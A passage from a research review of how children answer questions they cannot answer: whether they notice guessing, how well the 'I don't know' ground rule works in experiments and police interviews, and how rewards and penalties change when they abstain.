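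These results suggest that young children can notice when they are guessing. The three-year-olds had seen all three animals beforehand, so an answer should have come to mind as easily as it did in the experiment with two toys. In a separate study, the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question herself, and three-year-olds admitted ignorance on only 45% of trials. Perhaps they saw little point in admitting doubt to someone who already knew the answer.

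But the difference between 81% and 45% is uncertain. The statistical model for the study with the lower figure gave a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 76%, and Meyer and colleagues call their evidence for a social explanation mixed. Even 45% is about double what Rohwer and colleagues found in three-year-olds, although in both cases the person who hid the toy asked the question. Something else in the newer set-up may have helped, such as the blurry window, which makes it obvious to a child that she can't see.

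### Remembered events at seven and nine

By about seven, most children can recognise that they are guessing about a toy in a box. Memories of an event are harder to judge, especially once they have faded. In *Developmental changes in uncertainty monitoring during an event recall task*, von der Linden and Roebers (2006) showed 120 children, half aged seven and half aged nine, a seven-minute film about a treasure hunt and interviewed them two weeks later.

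The researchers asked 16 answerable and 12 unanswerable questions. Half of each kind were neutral requests for a detail, and half suggested one, such as that the children in the film had used candles to see in the dark. The children they interviewed said "I don't know" to 66.7% of the neutral unanswerable questions but only 13.2% of the suggestive ones.

After the interview, the children rated each of their answers as "not sure" (1), "somewhat sure" (2) or "really sure" (3). Wrong answers to answerable questions averaged 2.33, and invented answers to unanswerable questions averaged 2.13. Both age groups therefore sensed some difference between misremembering a detail and making one up. The difference was small, though, and on average they were slightly more than "somewhat sure" of the answers they had invented.

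Suggestive questions seem to have affected the children's confidence as well as their willingness to answer. The children rated their confidence in wrong answers about the same whether the question was suggestive or neutral. If the suggestions had only pressed them into giving answers they doubted, the many extra answers should have come with low ratings. This isn't conclusive, because children who felt pressed to answer might also have felt pressed to sound confident.

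Age mattered most for suggestive questions that had an answer. After these, the nine-year-olds were more confident on average when they were right (2.50) than when they were wrong (2.19), but the seven-year-olds were not (2.15 when right, 2.30 when wrong). After neutral questions, both age groups could tell their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well.

Better monitoring didn't lead to more abstention. Among children who went straight into the interview, the nine-year-olds said "I don't know" to 42.5% of the unanswerable questions and the seven-year-olds to 40.8%. When children said it, they seem to have meant it. The interviewer later asked how sure they were that they could pick the right answer from three options, and they gave lower ratings for these questions than for the ones they had answered.

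The other two-thirds of the children first watched an adult rate her confidence in six answers about a different film. She used the whole scale, including "not sure", and for half of these children she also gave reasons, such as having had to think for a long time. Watching her didn't improve the children's memory reports or their confidence ratings. von der Linden and Roebers suggest that children may need practice and feedback rather than a brief demonstration. The experiment was a weak test of whether children can learn abstention by example, because the adult showed them how to rate an answer but not how to withhold one.

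### Which explanation fits which children

Children under about six often invent answers when a possible answer comes easily to mind, as it does for yes/no questions and questions about colour. The best explanation is that they fail to notice that they don't know, though the results of Meyer and colleagues leave open how much they fail to notice this and how much they fail to report it to an adult who already knows the answer. When a wh- question brings no answer to mind, even three-year-olds usually admit that they don't know.

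From age six or seven, the expectation of an answer better explains why children guess at neutral yes/no questions. Children of this age usually admit to guessing when asked, and most of those who answered nonsensical questions later called them silly. The seven- to nine-year-olds in the prize game also became more accurate when they could skip questions, so they must have been able to tell good answers from bad ones. The adults who answered yes or no to unanswerable questions about a story presumably knew they were guessing too.

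It is harder to tell why children give wrong answers to suggestive questions about an event they saw weeks ago. At seven, poor monitoring probably accounts for many of the wrong answers. At nine, children are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so deference to the adult probably plays a larger part. The evidence for a change at six comes mainly from experiments with toys in boxes, and the change may happen later when children are asked about fading memories.

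An interviewer who doubts a child's answer could ask whether the child really knows or is just guessing. In the first experiment by Rohwer and colleagues, this question exposed most of the older children's guesses but few of the younger children's. Only three of the children who had seen the toy in the box withdrew their claim to know, so the question did little harm to correct answers. But these children had seen the toy seconds earlier, and a child asked about something that happened months ago might be quicker to doubt a true memory.

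## What changes when children are told they may say "I don't know"?

Interviewers can also try to prevent guesses by telling children beforehand that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. This should mainly help children who already sense that they are guessing, unless the instruction also teaches the others to recognise when they are guessing.

Brubacher and colleagues found 12 articles, reporting 15 experiments, in which some children heard this ground rule and others didn't. That is almost twice as many experiments as for any other rule. They decided against pooling the results into a single estimate because the experiments differed in the children's ages, the delay before the interview, whether the event was live, and whether the children practised saying "I don't know". Sorting the experiments by all of these left too few of each kind to analyse.

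A worse problem was that the differences went together. In all seven experiments with practice, the children had experienced a live event, and most of the interviews came about a week or more later. In the six without practice, half the events were films or stories, and four of the interviews took place within a day. If the practised rule had come out ahead, or behind, nobody could have said whether practice was the reason. (The other two experiments gave children feedback and prizes, so they fit neither group.)

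Brubacher and colleagues also warn that they reviewed only published work, which may favour experiments where the rule had an effect. None of the experiments had a delay of more than five weeks, although real witnesses may have to remember something from months ago.

### From a bare statement to a demonstration

The weakest form of the rule is to tell children once that they may say "I don't know". Peterson and Grant (2001), in *Forced-choice*, told this to half of a group of preschoolers and then asked them all yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The permission had no effect. The children almost never said "I don't know" to a yes/no question, but they said it more often when both options of a multiple-choice question were wrong, especially the younger ones. They evidently knew the phrase and were willing to use it, so a lack of permission probably didn't keep them from using it on yes/no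 questions. Ellis and colleagues (2003) also found that merely stating the rule to four- and five-year-olds had no effect.

Simply telling school-age children that they may say "I don't know" affects how they answer, but it doesn't always help. In an experiment Moston published in 1987, six-, eight- and ten-year-olds said "I don't know" more often after being told this, but their accuracy didn't improve. If accuracy here means the share of their answers that were right, they must have withheld right and wrong answers in about the same proportion as they had been giving them, as they would have by skipping questions at random.

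Endres and colleagues (1999) had more success by adding an example. In two experiments, they told children aged four to seven that if somebody asked how old the grandmother in the story was, the right reply would be "I don't know", because the story hadn't mentioned her age. The example takes only a few seconds longer than the bare statement, but it shows the child why "I don't know" is right. It also uses the story that the later questions are about, so the child doesn't have to work out how a general rule about conversation applies to it.

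In Nesbitt and Markham (1999), three- to five-year-olds spent 20 minutes watching a fox puppet in situations where he ought to say "I don't know". They then saw a video and heard a story that contained false information about the video. After a short delay and a reminder of the rule, they said "I don't know" more often than children who hadn't watched the puppet, and a larger share of their responses was correct. The demonstration therefore worked at an age when permission alone had failed. But the reminder may explain some of the improvement, and the children had to remember the lesson only briefly.

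A warning that doesn't tell children how to reply can have side effects. Brubacher and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Warren, Hulse-Trotter and Tubbs told first graders, sixth graders and adults that some questions about a story would be "tricky", and asked them to report only what they really remembered. All three groups went along with fewer leading questions. But when the researchers then told participants they hadn't done well, the first graders who had heard the warning were more likely to change their answers to ordinary questions. Endres and colleagues also warned children about tricky questions, but told them to answer those questions with "I don't know". Brubacher and colleagues think this may explain why the youngest children in that study benefited.

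### Does practice help?

In the experiments with practice, the interviewer had children try out the rule on questions they couldn't answer. Four of the five articles found benefits. The exception was a 2001 experiment by Geddie and colleagues with children aged three to six, even though its training was unusually thorough. The children practised several rules, repeated them back, and had to answer a test question on each one before the interview began.

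Brubacher and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failure. One assistant taught the rules and a different one conducted the interview, so the children may have thought the rules applied only to the first. The children also answered 69% of the misleading questions correctly, which left less room for improvement than usual.

The National Children's Advocacy Center's *Administering Interview Instructions in Forensic Interviews of Children* (2023), an annotated bibliography, includes a 2015 experiment by Danby and colleagues. They read three ground rules to 260 children aged five to nine and had half of them practise. Because this compares practice with simply stating the rules in one experiment, delays and live events don't complicate the comparison. Practice made the children more likely to use the "I don't know" rule, but not the rules about saying "I don't understand" and correcting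 the interviewer. Brown and colleagues add that the children who practised didn't give more accurate accounts.

A more recent experiment, with adults, also included a group that heard no rules. In *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events*, Earhart, Brubacher and colleagues (2024) interviewed 117 people about an important event in their lives, such as a wedding or a serious injury. The table shows how often each group said "I don't know".

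| What the adults heard first | Number of adults | Average number of "I don't know" replies |
|---|---|---|
| No ground rules | 41 | 0.68 |
| Three rules, stated | 42 | 0.74 |
| Three rules, stated and practised | 34 | 1.15 |

Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant. One of the practice questions asked what the person had eaten for lunch on a particular day in 2012, which nearly everyone recognised as unanswerable. Practice may have helped by convincing people that the interviewer would accept "I don't know", rather than by fixing the rule in memory. The adults who practised did remember more of the rules at the end, but those who could recall the "I don't know" rule hadn't used it more than those who couldn't.

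The interviewers had no record of what had happened at the weddings, so the experiment can't show whether the extra "I don't know" replies replaced guesses or genuine memories.

Brown and colleagues doubt that a brief exercise can change how children behave in an interview. Research on learning suggests that people apply a new skill to another task more easily when the two tasks are similar and when they have practised a lot. But interviewers usually offer one simple example that has little to do with the event. The question about the grandmother came from the same story as the test, so its success fits this argument.

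But a direct test found no such benefit. Lawrence (2021), in *Ground Rules in Forensic Interviews*, staged an event at school for 93 children aged 5 to 12 and interviewed them two to three weeks later. A control group heard no rules, while the other children practised them in ways that resembled the real interview to different degrees. The groups didn't differ significantly in how they handled questions meant to draw out an "I don't know", or in their general accuracy. With 93 children spread over at least four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

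Reminding children of the rule may help more than refining how they practice it. In one experiment in *Examining interview ground rules in formal interviews with children*, a 2022 thesis by Rodriguez Steen, children reminded of the "I don't understand" rule asked for clarification of tricky questions more often. Reminders might have a similar effect on saying "I don't know", but noticing that a question is confusing is different from noticing that one lacks the answer.

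### When children abstain too much

Training that only encourages children to say "I don't know" can discourage them from giving answers they do know. This happened in the first of two studies reported in *'What colour is your pet dinosaur?'* (Gee, Gregory and Pipe, 1999). Across both studies, the researchers interviewed 157 children aged 9 to 13 about a visit to a science centre, usually a week or so after the visit, and trained half of them before the interview.

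In the first version of the training, the interviewer told the children to say when they didn't know an answer or thought there wasn't one. The children then practised on questions such as whether the interviewer's middle name was Barbara or Jane, and what colour their pet dinosaur was. The interviewer praised them for saying "I don't know" and told them they could correct her. Trained children made fewer errors on misleading questions than untrained children, but also gave fewer right answers to ordinary questions.

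The right response to every practice question was to abstain or object, so the children may have drawn the reasonable but unintended conclusion that the interviewer seldom wanted an answer.

In the second study, Gee and colleagues also encouraged children during training to answer ordinary questions and praised them for correct answers. Trained children again made fewer errors on misleading questions, and this time they gave as many right answers as untrained children.

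Saywitz and Moan-Hardie had taken the same two steps in 1994 with seven-year-olds, whom they interviewed two weeks after a live event. Their training was more elaborate, with discussion, demonstrations and feedback, and children learned to tell themselves things like "I won't go along". The first version led to more "I don't know" replies but fewer correct answers. In the second, they also encouraged children to answer whenever they understood the question and could remember the answer.

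Neither team compared the old and new training within one experiment, which weakens the evidence for this remedy. In Gee and colleagues' second study, the children were also no older than 11 and were interviewed about a day sooner, and both differences could have affected the result. Still, two teams working with children of different ages found the same problem and solved it in much the same way.

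Some right answers to closed questions are lucky guesses. An interviewer who can't tell these from memories is better off without them, so a drop in right answers is not always a loss. Counting right answers doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from memories.

Children who over-abstain might also say less when they describe an event in their own words. Kitchin (2021), in *Does the Way We Teach Children Interview Ground Rules Impact the Number...*, tested this with children aged 5 to 12 who received either no training in the interview ground rules, the standard training, or one of two more intensive kinds. The training made no significant difference to how many details they gave, though Kitchin notes that a larger sample is needed to confirm this.

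### Maltreated children and the cost of the rule

The most discouraging results come from the two studies of maltreated children that McWilliams and colleagues published in 2021. In the first, one group practised saying "I don't know", a second group also stated aloud that they would say it, and a third received no instructions. The spoken commitment made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to help because young children in earlier experiments were more likely to keep a promise not to cheat if they said it themselves.

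Extracts from the article in Palo Alto University's *Color coding, numbering, and “Wh”- questions in child interviews* give separate results for details that were in the video and details that weren't. For details that were in the video, the first study found a drop in wrong answers that could have been due to chance, and no drop in right answers. In the second study, which had more children, the instruction significantly reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced right answers, with an effect of similar size.

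In both studies, children who had heard the instruction were less likely to point out that something they were asked about wasn't in the video. A child who says "I don't know" when asked the colour of a nonexistent car avoids inventing a colour, but leaves the interviewer still believing there was a car. In the second study, the researchers also told some children to correct the interviewer, but this didn't restore the corrections.

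Children guess most when asked about colour and number, but the instruction reduced corrections more on the other wh- questions.

McWilliams and colleagues conclude that the children had simply become more inclined to say "I don't know" to everything. The similar effects on right and wrong answers don't quite prove this. Suppose that, without the instruction, children would get 60 of 100 answerable questions right, get 20 wrong, and say "I don't know" to the other 20. The table shows what could happen if the instruction led them to say "I don't know" to 20 more. The numbers are invented, and λ is again the number of points lost for a wrong answer.

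| Which answers disappear | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 75% | 40 | 0 |
| 20 at random | 45 | 15 | 75% | 30 | 0 |
| 10 right and 10 wrong | 50 | 10 | 83% | 40 | 20 |
| 20 wrong | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60 | 60 |

When children have three times as many right answers as wrong ones, skipping questions at random loses three right answers for every wrong one. If they instead lose as many wrong answers as right ones, their accuracy rises, and they must have some idea which of their answers are doubtful. So the children in the second study may have done better than chance at choosing which questions to skip, though they still chose badly.

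Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer. An instruction that removes r right answers and w wrong ones changes the score by λw − r, so it pays only if

**λ > r / w.**

If telling children they may say "I don't know" prevents as many right answers as wrong ones, it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Many people would accept that in a criminal case, where a wrong detail could help convict somebody, but it is harder to accept when the lost right answer might have protected the child.

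### Why the results differ

Waterman and Blades got a much more encouraging result in 2011, when they interviewed six- and eight-year-olds the day after an event in the children's classroom. Their instructions led the younger children to say "I don't know" to more of the unanswerable questions without reducing correct answers to the answerable ones.

Part of the explanation is that the two teams tested different instructions. According to Brubacher and colleagues, Waterman and Blades gave all the children permission to say "I don't know", including the control group. The other children were also told that the interviewer hadn't been there. This gives children a reason to stop guessing, but an equally good reason to report whatever they remember, since the interviewer has no other way of finding out. The instruction that McWilliams and colleagues tested encouraged only abstention.

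Age probably matters too. The maltreated children were 5.6 years old on average, and in the experiments with toys in boxes, most children under six didn't recognise that they were guessing. McWilliams and colleagues suggest that if children feel free to say "I don't know" but can't monitor how certain they are, they will say it indiscriminately. They may also forget the instruction or fail to apply it, because young children find it hard to keep a rule in mind while doing something else.

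But weak monitoring can't be the whole explanation, because the first training by Gee and colleagues reduced the number of correct answers from children aged 9 to 13. Adults also react this way to some extent. Earhart, Brubacher and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Scoboria and Fisico in which students who were encouraged to say "I don't know" made fewer errors, but said it more often to both answerable and unanswerable questions.

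Koriat and Goldsmith's simulation showed that people who require more confidence before answering give fewer right answers, even when they are good at judging which of their answers are right. The loss disappears only if they hold nearly all their right answers with high confidence. That may have been true of children remembering what happened in their own classroom the day before, while children who had watched a video may have been unsure of more of their right answers.

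The children's history of maltreatment could also have affected the results, perhaps by making them more wary of displeasing an adult. McWilliams and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no comparison group of children without that history. They are reluctant to advise interviewers against the rule, because other research supports it for older children and for children who haven't been maltreated, and because going through the rules gives a child time to settle in.

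The content of the instruction is the best supported of these explanations. When Gee and colleagues changed what they taught, children no longer gave fewer right answers, even though they were of similar ages and were recalling the same kind of visit. If this explanation is right, age would determine how much teaching a child needs before she can use the rule only for questions she can't answer.

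### Adding a second rule

If explaining why the interviewer needs honest answers preserves correct answers, combining that explanation with permission to abstain should be useful. Mulder and Vrij (1996), in *Explaining Conversation Rules to Children*, tested the combination with 114 children aged 4 to 10 at a school in Amsterdam. After a staged event, one group was told that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer, another that the interviewer couldn't help them with the answers, a third was told both rules, and a fourth was told neither.

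The rules substantially reduced wrong answers to misleading questions. Brubacher and colleagues report that children who had heard both rules used "I don't know" more strategically than those who had heard only one. However, the interview contained only one open-ended request and three misleading questions. Because it included no ordinary questions about specific details, the researchers couldn't tell whether the children had started to withhold things they knew.

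*An Examination of “Don't Know” Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children* (Earhart, La Rooy and colleagues, 2014) found that telling children they may say "I don't know" made no difference in real interviews. It also makes a common generalisation about experiments, that this instruction increases "I don't know" replies to misleading questions and leaves replies to other questions unchanged. It cites three articles for this, including one by Mulder and Vrij and one by Waterman and Blades, whose control group also had permission to say "I don't know". Neither of these two is good evidence that permission by itself doesn't reduce correct answers.

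Cordón, Saetermoe and Goodman (2005), in *Facilitating children's accurate responses*, designed their study to separate the effect of the rules' content from the effect of the time and attention spent teaching them. The 40 children, aged three to six, had spent time with a "teaching assistant". Some learned three useful rules: that the interviewer didn't know what had happened, that some questions might be tricky, and that they could say "I don't know". Others learned fewer of these, plus enough placebo rules, such as "We take turns", to keep the total the same.

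Children who learned all three useful rules gave a smaller proportion of incorrect responses than the other children, whether the interviewer was neutral, repeated questions or was accusatory. The placebo rules make it unlikely that the children improved just because an adult spent time preparing them. But 40 children are very few for so many combinations of rules and interview styles, and a smaller proportion of incorrect responses doesn't show whether the children also gave fewer correct ones.

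Teaching children more rules doesn't always help. Geddie and colleagues taught several without any effect, and in the second study by McWilliams and colleagues, the rule about correcting the interviewer didn't help children do so. Children may need to see what a correction looks like. Krackow and Lynn (2010) showed four- to eight-year-olds a video of a boy called Johnny who sometimes failed to correct an adult's mistakes, explained what he should have said, and had the children practise. They also explained that adults who weren't there don't know the answers. The four- and five-year-olds became about as good at resisting misleading questions as the seven- and eight-year-olds, who were already close to perfect.

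In their second experiment, Waterman and Blades found another way to help that didn't rely on telling children when to abstain. They let some of the children describe the classroom event in their own words before the questions began. These children said "I don't know" more often to unanswerable yes/no questions, and the six-year-olds among them also gave more correct answers to the answerable questions.

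A stricter criterion would have reduced the number of answers, so it can't explain the increase in correct ones. More likely, going through the whole event first helped the children remember details and notice what hadn't been part of it. Brubacher and colleagues suggest teaching the rule during a similar exercise, in which the child first describes a recent, harmless outing. If a child has just talked about a trip to the soccer park, for example, the interviewer could ask what happened there after the child left.

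## Do children apply the rule in real interviews?

Right after teaching the rule, an interviewer can check whether the child understands it by asking a question like "What is my dog's name?" Most school-age children correctly say that they don't know. But the interviewer needs the child to say so later, when asked about something in the event that the child doesn't remember.

### Passing the practice question

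In *Children's performance on ground rules questions*, Dickinson, Brubacher and Poole (2015) asked 501 children, aged 4 to 12, five practice questions about ground rules and two questions about whether they would follow the rules. The children did well on individual questions, but few answered all of them correctly. The rules about telling the truth and not guessing were the easiest.

Brown and colleagues report that four- and five-year-olds had more trouble with the rule about correcting the interviewer, while most children could handle several rules by about seven. Yet 39% of the eight- and nine-year-olds failed at least one. A failure rate that high can occur even when children do well on each question, because a child with a 90% chance of passing each of five unrelated questions has a 41% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵).

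Children also do fairly well in real interviews. Fessinger, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) examined 241 American forensic interviews with children aged 4 to 12 in *Setting the ground rules*. The highly trained interviewers routinely explained and practised the rules, though how often depended on the child's age. Children often answered the practice questions correctly, but younger children did so less often.

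The question about the dog is easier than most later questions. The child has just heard the right reply, and she has no memories of the dog to confuse with a guess. In the experiments with toys in boxes, even three-year-olds almost always admitted they didn't know when they had seen no toys beforehand.

### From practice to interview

Brown and colleagues followed 99 children from the practice questions to the end of an interview. The children had taken part in a first-aid session at school, where they bandaged each other and saw a staged argument. A week later, an interviewer taught them three rules: to tell the truth, to say "I don't know" and to correct her mistakes. To practise saying "I don't know", she asked what was in her pocket, and children who got this wrong had a second try with her bag. She then asked about the session, mostly with open requests such as "Tell me about that time".

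Of the 99 children, 44 had mild or moderate intellectual disabilities. The researchers compared these 44 with children of the same age and with younger children of the same mental age. In the table, "don't know" replies include "I'm not sure", "I can't remember" and "I don't understand".

| Children | Average age | Average mental age | Passed "I don't know" practice first time | "Don't know" replies per interview | Accuracy |
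|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate disability | 9.9 | 5.2 | 50% | 11.1 | 77% |
| No disability, youngest | 5.2 | 5.4 | 64% | 14.1 | 82% |
| Mild disability | 9.7 | 6.9 | 78% | 12.0 | 86% |
| No disability, middle | 7.1 | 7.3 | 88% | 10.8 | 90% |
| No disability, oldest | 10.3 | 11.1 | 96% | 7.4 | 91% |

Brown and colleagues conclude that children used the rules sparingly, which is truer of corrections (an average of 1.2 per interview) than of "don't know" replies (10.4). Children's performance on the practice questions didn't predict how often they gave either kind of reply in the interview.

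That finding is weaker evidence against practice than it may seem. Most children passed, so their scores differed too little to predict much. The number of "don't know" replies also depends on how much a child has forgotten, so a child who remembers everything can follow the rule without ever saying "don't know". Every child heard the rules, so the experiment can't show whether hearing them helped.

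At the end of the interview, the children answered 16 suggestive questions. Children who said "I don't know" to more of them scored lower, probably because of how the researchers calculated the scores. They divided each child's number of correct responses by 16 and presumably didn't count "I don't know" as correct, so an "I don't know" lowered the score as much as a wrong answer did.

Children can pass a practice question without going on to use the rule, and this is clearer for rules other than "I don't know". In *The Effects of Practice on Children's Ability to Apply Ground Rules*, Danby, Brubacher and colleagues (2015) found that children accurately answered practice questions about saying they didn't understand and about correcting the interviewer, but practice didn't make them use those rules more. The researchers judged the usual brief practice adequate only for the "I don't know" rule.

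### What happened in police interviews

In 2014, Earhart and colleagues examined transcripts of 76 interviews that police officers and social workers in England and Wales conducted between 1994 and 1997. The children were aged 4 to 13 and alleged sexual abuse, and there was strong reason to suspect it in every case. In half of the interviews, the interviewer had told the child that they could say "I don't know", but had not had them practice doing so. The researchers matched each of these with an interview without the rule, based on the child's age, the severity of the abuse, whether it had happened more than once, and the child's relationship to the suspect.

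Children who had heard the rule said "I don't know", or something similar, 7.05 times on average, compared with 7.08 times for those who hadn't. Individual children ranged from 0 to 33. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 2.8 fewer replies to 2.7 more, so the rule could have had a moderate effect that the study missed. The rule could also have changed which questions children declined without changing the total. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no independent record of what had happened to the children.

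Children replied "don't know" to only about 6% of what the interviewers said. They did so more often after wh- questions (8%) than after closed questions that didn't suggest an answer (4%), the same pattern as in the experiments. Some children added a guess, such as "I don't know, but I think it was before Christmas". Children aged four to six did this in 3% of their "don't know" replies and those aged ten and over in 30%. Such an answer is useful because it gives the interviewer a lead and warns her that it may be wrong.

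Interviewers accepted 71% of the "don't know" replies. They ignored another 22% and kept asking about the same topic, and they openly rejected the other 7%, for example by expressing disbelief or suggesting an answer. When they didn't accept a reply, 69% of their next questions were narrower or more suggestive than the previous one. After saying they didn't know, children still answered 81% of these follow-up questions.

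Some of those answers may have been true. A child who can't say when something happened may still know whether it was before Christmas, and a narrower question could help her remember. But the interviewer can't tell such an answer from a guess made under pressure, and the experiments on forced answers suggest that a child may later remember her guess as fact.

Interviewers who had told the child that she could say "I don't know" were no more likely to accept that reply. They rejected 31% of "I don't know" replies, compared with 27% for other interviewers. Children who had heard the rule were also no better at sticking to "I don't know" when questioned further. They answered 85% of the follow-up questions and the other children answered 73%, though this difference could be due to chance.

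Earhart and colleagues suggest that interviewers keep asking because they need details for the case, or because they suspect that the child remembers but doesn't want to talk. The transcripts give little support to that suspicion. After adjusting for the length of the interview, children who more often said "I don't know" gave, if anything, slightly more details.

### Why the rule may make little difference

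The simplest explanation for the result in the police interviews is that none of the children had practised the rule. In experiments too, telling children the rule without practice often has little effect. But practice also fails in some experiments, and this explanation can't account for those failures.

Children may forget the rule by the time they need it. One thesis found that reminders affected how often children asked for clarification, which is consistent with this. Adults seem to remember the rules. In *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events*, 71 of the 76 adults who had heard the rules remembered them afterwards, at least in outline. There is no equally direct evidence for children.

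Brown and colleagues think that younger children may remember a rule but not recognise when it applies. This would explain how a child can pass the practice question but still guess later, when she doesn't notice that she doesn't know the answer. The experiments on whether children notice their own ignorance make this plausible for children under six, and for older children whose memories have faded.

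Children may also fail to apply the rule because weak impulse control leads them to answer before they think of it. If so, younger children should follow the rule less. But Earhart and colleagues found no reliable difference between age groups in how often children said "I don't know", and Brown and colleagues found that the youngest children said it more often than the oldest. Neither team measured impulse control, and these counts don't rule it out as an explanation, because younger children probably remember less and so have more reason to say "I don't know".

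Interviewers who reject "I don't know" and keep asking may undo the rule's effect. The rule is meant to reassure the child that this answer won't bring disapproval, and rejecting it suggests that it will. This might help explain why the rule worked better in experiments, where interviewers need answers less. But a rejection can only affect what the child does afterwards, so if rejections were the main reason for the difference, children who had heard the rule should have said "I don't know" more often early in the interview and less often once an interviewer had rejected it. Earhart and colleagues didn't report whether this happened.

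Finally, children may have few occasions to use the rule. When an interviewer says "Tell me what happened", the child chooses what to report and can leave out whatever she doesn't know. Brown and colleagues give this as one reason the children in their study seldom used the rules. The children made an average of 5.1 corrections when asked the 16 suggestive questions, about four times as many as in the whole main interview.

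This can't be the whole explanation either. The police interviews contained few open requests, and Brubacher and colleagues say that even well-run interviews contain many specific questions. In Lawrence's Wellington thesis, *Ground Rules in Forensic Interviews*, practice made no significant difference to "I don't know" replies, even though interviewers asked difficult questions throughout to give children reason to use the rules. At least some of the practice had an effect, because for the "I don't understand" rule, children who had practised responded differently from those who hadn't heard the rules.

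In the police interviews, the main obstacles are probably pressure from interviewers and lack of practice, since both appear in the transcripts. In experiments where children practise the rule and interviewers are patient, a more likely obstacle is that children don't recognise when the rule applies.

### Current advice to interviewers

Interview guidelines still recommend the rule. Department of Justice Canada describes the evidence for ground rules as "somewhat mixed", but includes them in the introductory part of an interview and advises interviewers to have the child practise them, for instance with the question about the dog's name. Interviewers also commonly tell the child that they don't know what happened to her. Many guidelines also have the child describe a neutral event, either before or after the rules, but there is no evidence yet on which order is better.

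*Developmental Differences in Interview Instructions*, an interviewer guide from the National Children's Advocacy Center's online library (CALiO), recommends adapting the practice to the child's age, considering more than one practice question for each rule, and using questions related to what the child has already talked about. These suggestions are sensible, but Lawrence's results do not support the last one. Earhart and colleagues recommend that interviewers accept "I don't know" when they hear it, which requires no preparation time.

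Improving the questions may help more than improving the rules. In their 2026 review, *Research on the use of ground rules in interviews with children*, Brubacher and Brown emphasise practice but note its limits with younger children, and they stress asking the right questions above all. Small changes to a closed question may not be enough. Department of Justice Canada describes research in which interviewers added "or something else" to questions that offered two options. When "something else" was correct, preschoolers chose it only about a third of the time, no better than chance.

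Even if a practice question doesn't teach the child much, her answer can help the interviewer decide how to question her. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, children who did better on the "I don't know" practice later gave more accurate accounts (a correlation of 0.39). The link disappeared once the researchers accounted for developmental level and other measures, so practice scores probably predicted accuracy because they reflected development. The scores are still useful to an interviewer who knows only the child's age. Only half of the children with moderate disabilities passed the first question, compared with 96% of the oldest children without disabilities, who were only slightly older.

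Jol and Stommel (2024), in *Practicing ground rules in police interviews with child witnesses*, report that some police officers already use the questions this way, sometimes taking a wrong answer as a sign that they should be especially careful not to steer the child. A single wrong answer is weak evidence, though. Brown and colleagues point out that asking what is in the interviewer's pocket may invite a guess such as "money", which a child could offer without believing she knows the answer.

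A practice question can also show the interviewer how a particular child expresses uncertainty. Henderson and Lyon's *Children's Signaling of Incomprehension* (2020) examined 446 interviews about abuse to see whether practising the "I don't understand" rule could do this. Older children more often said explicitly that they didn't understand. CALiO's *How Children Signal Incomprehension* advises interviewers to note the child's wording during practice because she may use it again. The same advice could apply to admissions of ignorance. In the police interviews, only 41% of these admissions took the form "I don't know". The rest were replies such as "I don't remember" or "I'm not too sure", which an interviewer waiting for the exact words of the rule could miss.

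## How do rewards and penalties change children's answers?

A child who is told she may say "I don't know" still has to work out how much a mistake matters. In a game for points, the researcher tells her how many points she gains for a right answer and loses for a wrong one. The researcher can then compare her decisions with the ones that would have earned the most points, which is impossible with a police interview.

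### Skipping questions for a prize

Koriat and colleagues ran the prize game in three experiments at a school in northern Israel. The first had 160 children, half aged about seven to nine and half about ten to twelve. They watched a five-minute slide show about a family whose cat climbed an electricity pole just before a picnic. They then answered 30 questions, either by writing their own answers or by choosing from five options. The slide show contained the answer to every question.

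Half of the children could skip questions. They won a point for each right answer, lost a point for each wrong one, and neither won nor lost by skipping. More points would earn a better prize. The researchers advised these children to consider skipping when they were unsure. They also checked that the children understood the rules by asking, for example, how many points they would win with four right answers and four wrong ones. The other children had to answer everything, even if they had to guess.

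Children who could skip questions got 80.9% of their answers right, compared with 68.4% for those who couldn't. However, the share of all questions they answered correctly was about 5 percentage points lower, because they skipped some they would have got right. They skipped an average of 6.6 questions, and only 4 of the 80 children skipped none.

The researchers then had these children take the test again and answer every question. The children got 24.3% of the skipped questions right, compared with 81.9% of the ones they had chosen to answer. Of the 80 children, 75 were more accurate in the game, where they could skip questions, than when they had to answer everything.

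However, only the children who could skip were playing for prizes, whereas Koriat and Goldsmith gave everybody the same incentive in similar experiments with adults in 1994. The prizes might have made the children try harder to remember, which could have raised their accuracy even without skipping. Koriat and colleagues reply that trying harder should have led to more right answers, but these children gave fewer. The low accuracy of the skipped answers also suggests that skipping accounts for most of the improvement. But the experiment had no group that could skip without playing for prizes, so it can't show whether children would have skipped as selectively without them.

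When children could skip questions, about 16% of the older children's answers were wrong, compared with 23% of the younger children's. Both age groups skipped about equally often, although the younger children knew fewer of the answers and so had more reason to skip. The younger children may have been more willing to risk a wrong answer, or less able to tell which of their answers were likely to be wrong. Koriat and colleagues didn't collect confidence ratings, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

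When both groups could skip questions, children who chose from five options were more accurate than those who wrote their own answers (84.0% and 77.9%). One of the five options was always right, so a child who recognised it did not need to guess. This result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that children guess more when a question supplies the possible answers, because an interviewer who asks whether a hat was red or blue is offering two answers that may both be wrong.

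### Did the children skip the right questions?

When a wrong answer loses one point, the break-even confidence is 50%. The accuracy of the skipped answers was well below this on average, even among the older children with five options, who got 37% of them right, so the children were right to skip most of these questions. The average child skipped 6.6 questions and would have got about 1.8 right and 4.8 wrong, so skipping saved her 3 points.

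The children got 82% of the answers they gave right, but they may still have skipped too few questions. A child could reach this average with many answers she was sure of and a few that were little better than guesses. Whether she skipped enough depends on how often her most doubtful answers were right, and the second experiment gives a rough idea of this.

In that experiment, 80 other children from the same school played under a much harsher rule. They won a point for each right answer but would lose all their points if they got one wrong. These children skipped 10.0 questions on average and were 87.9% accurate. Their memories were about as good as the first group's. When they had to answer every question, the first group got 68.9% right and the second got 67.6%.

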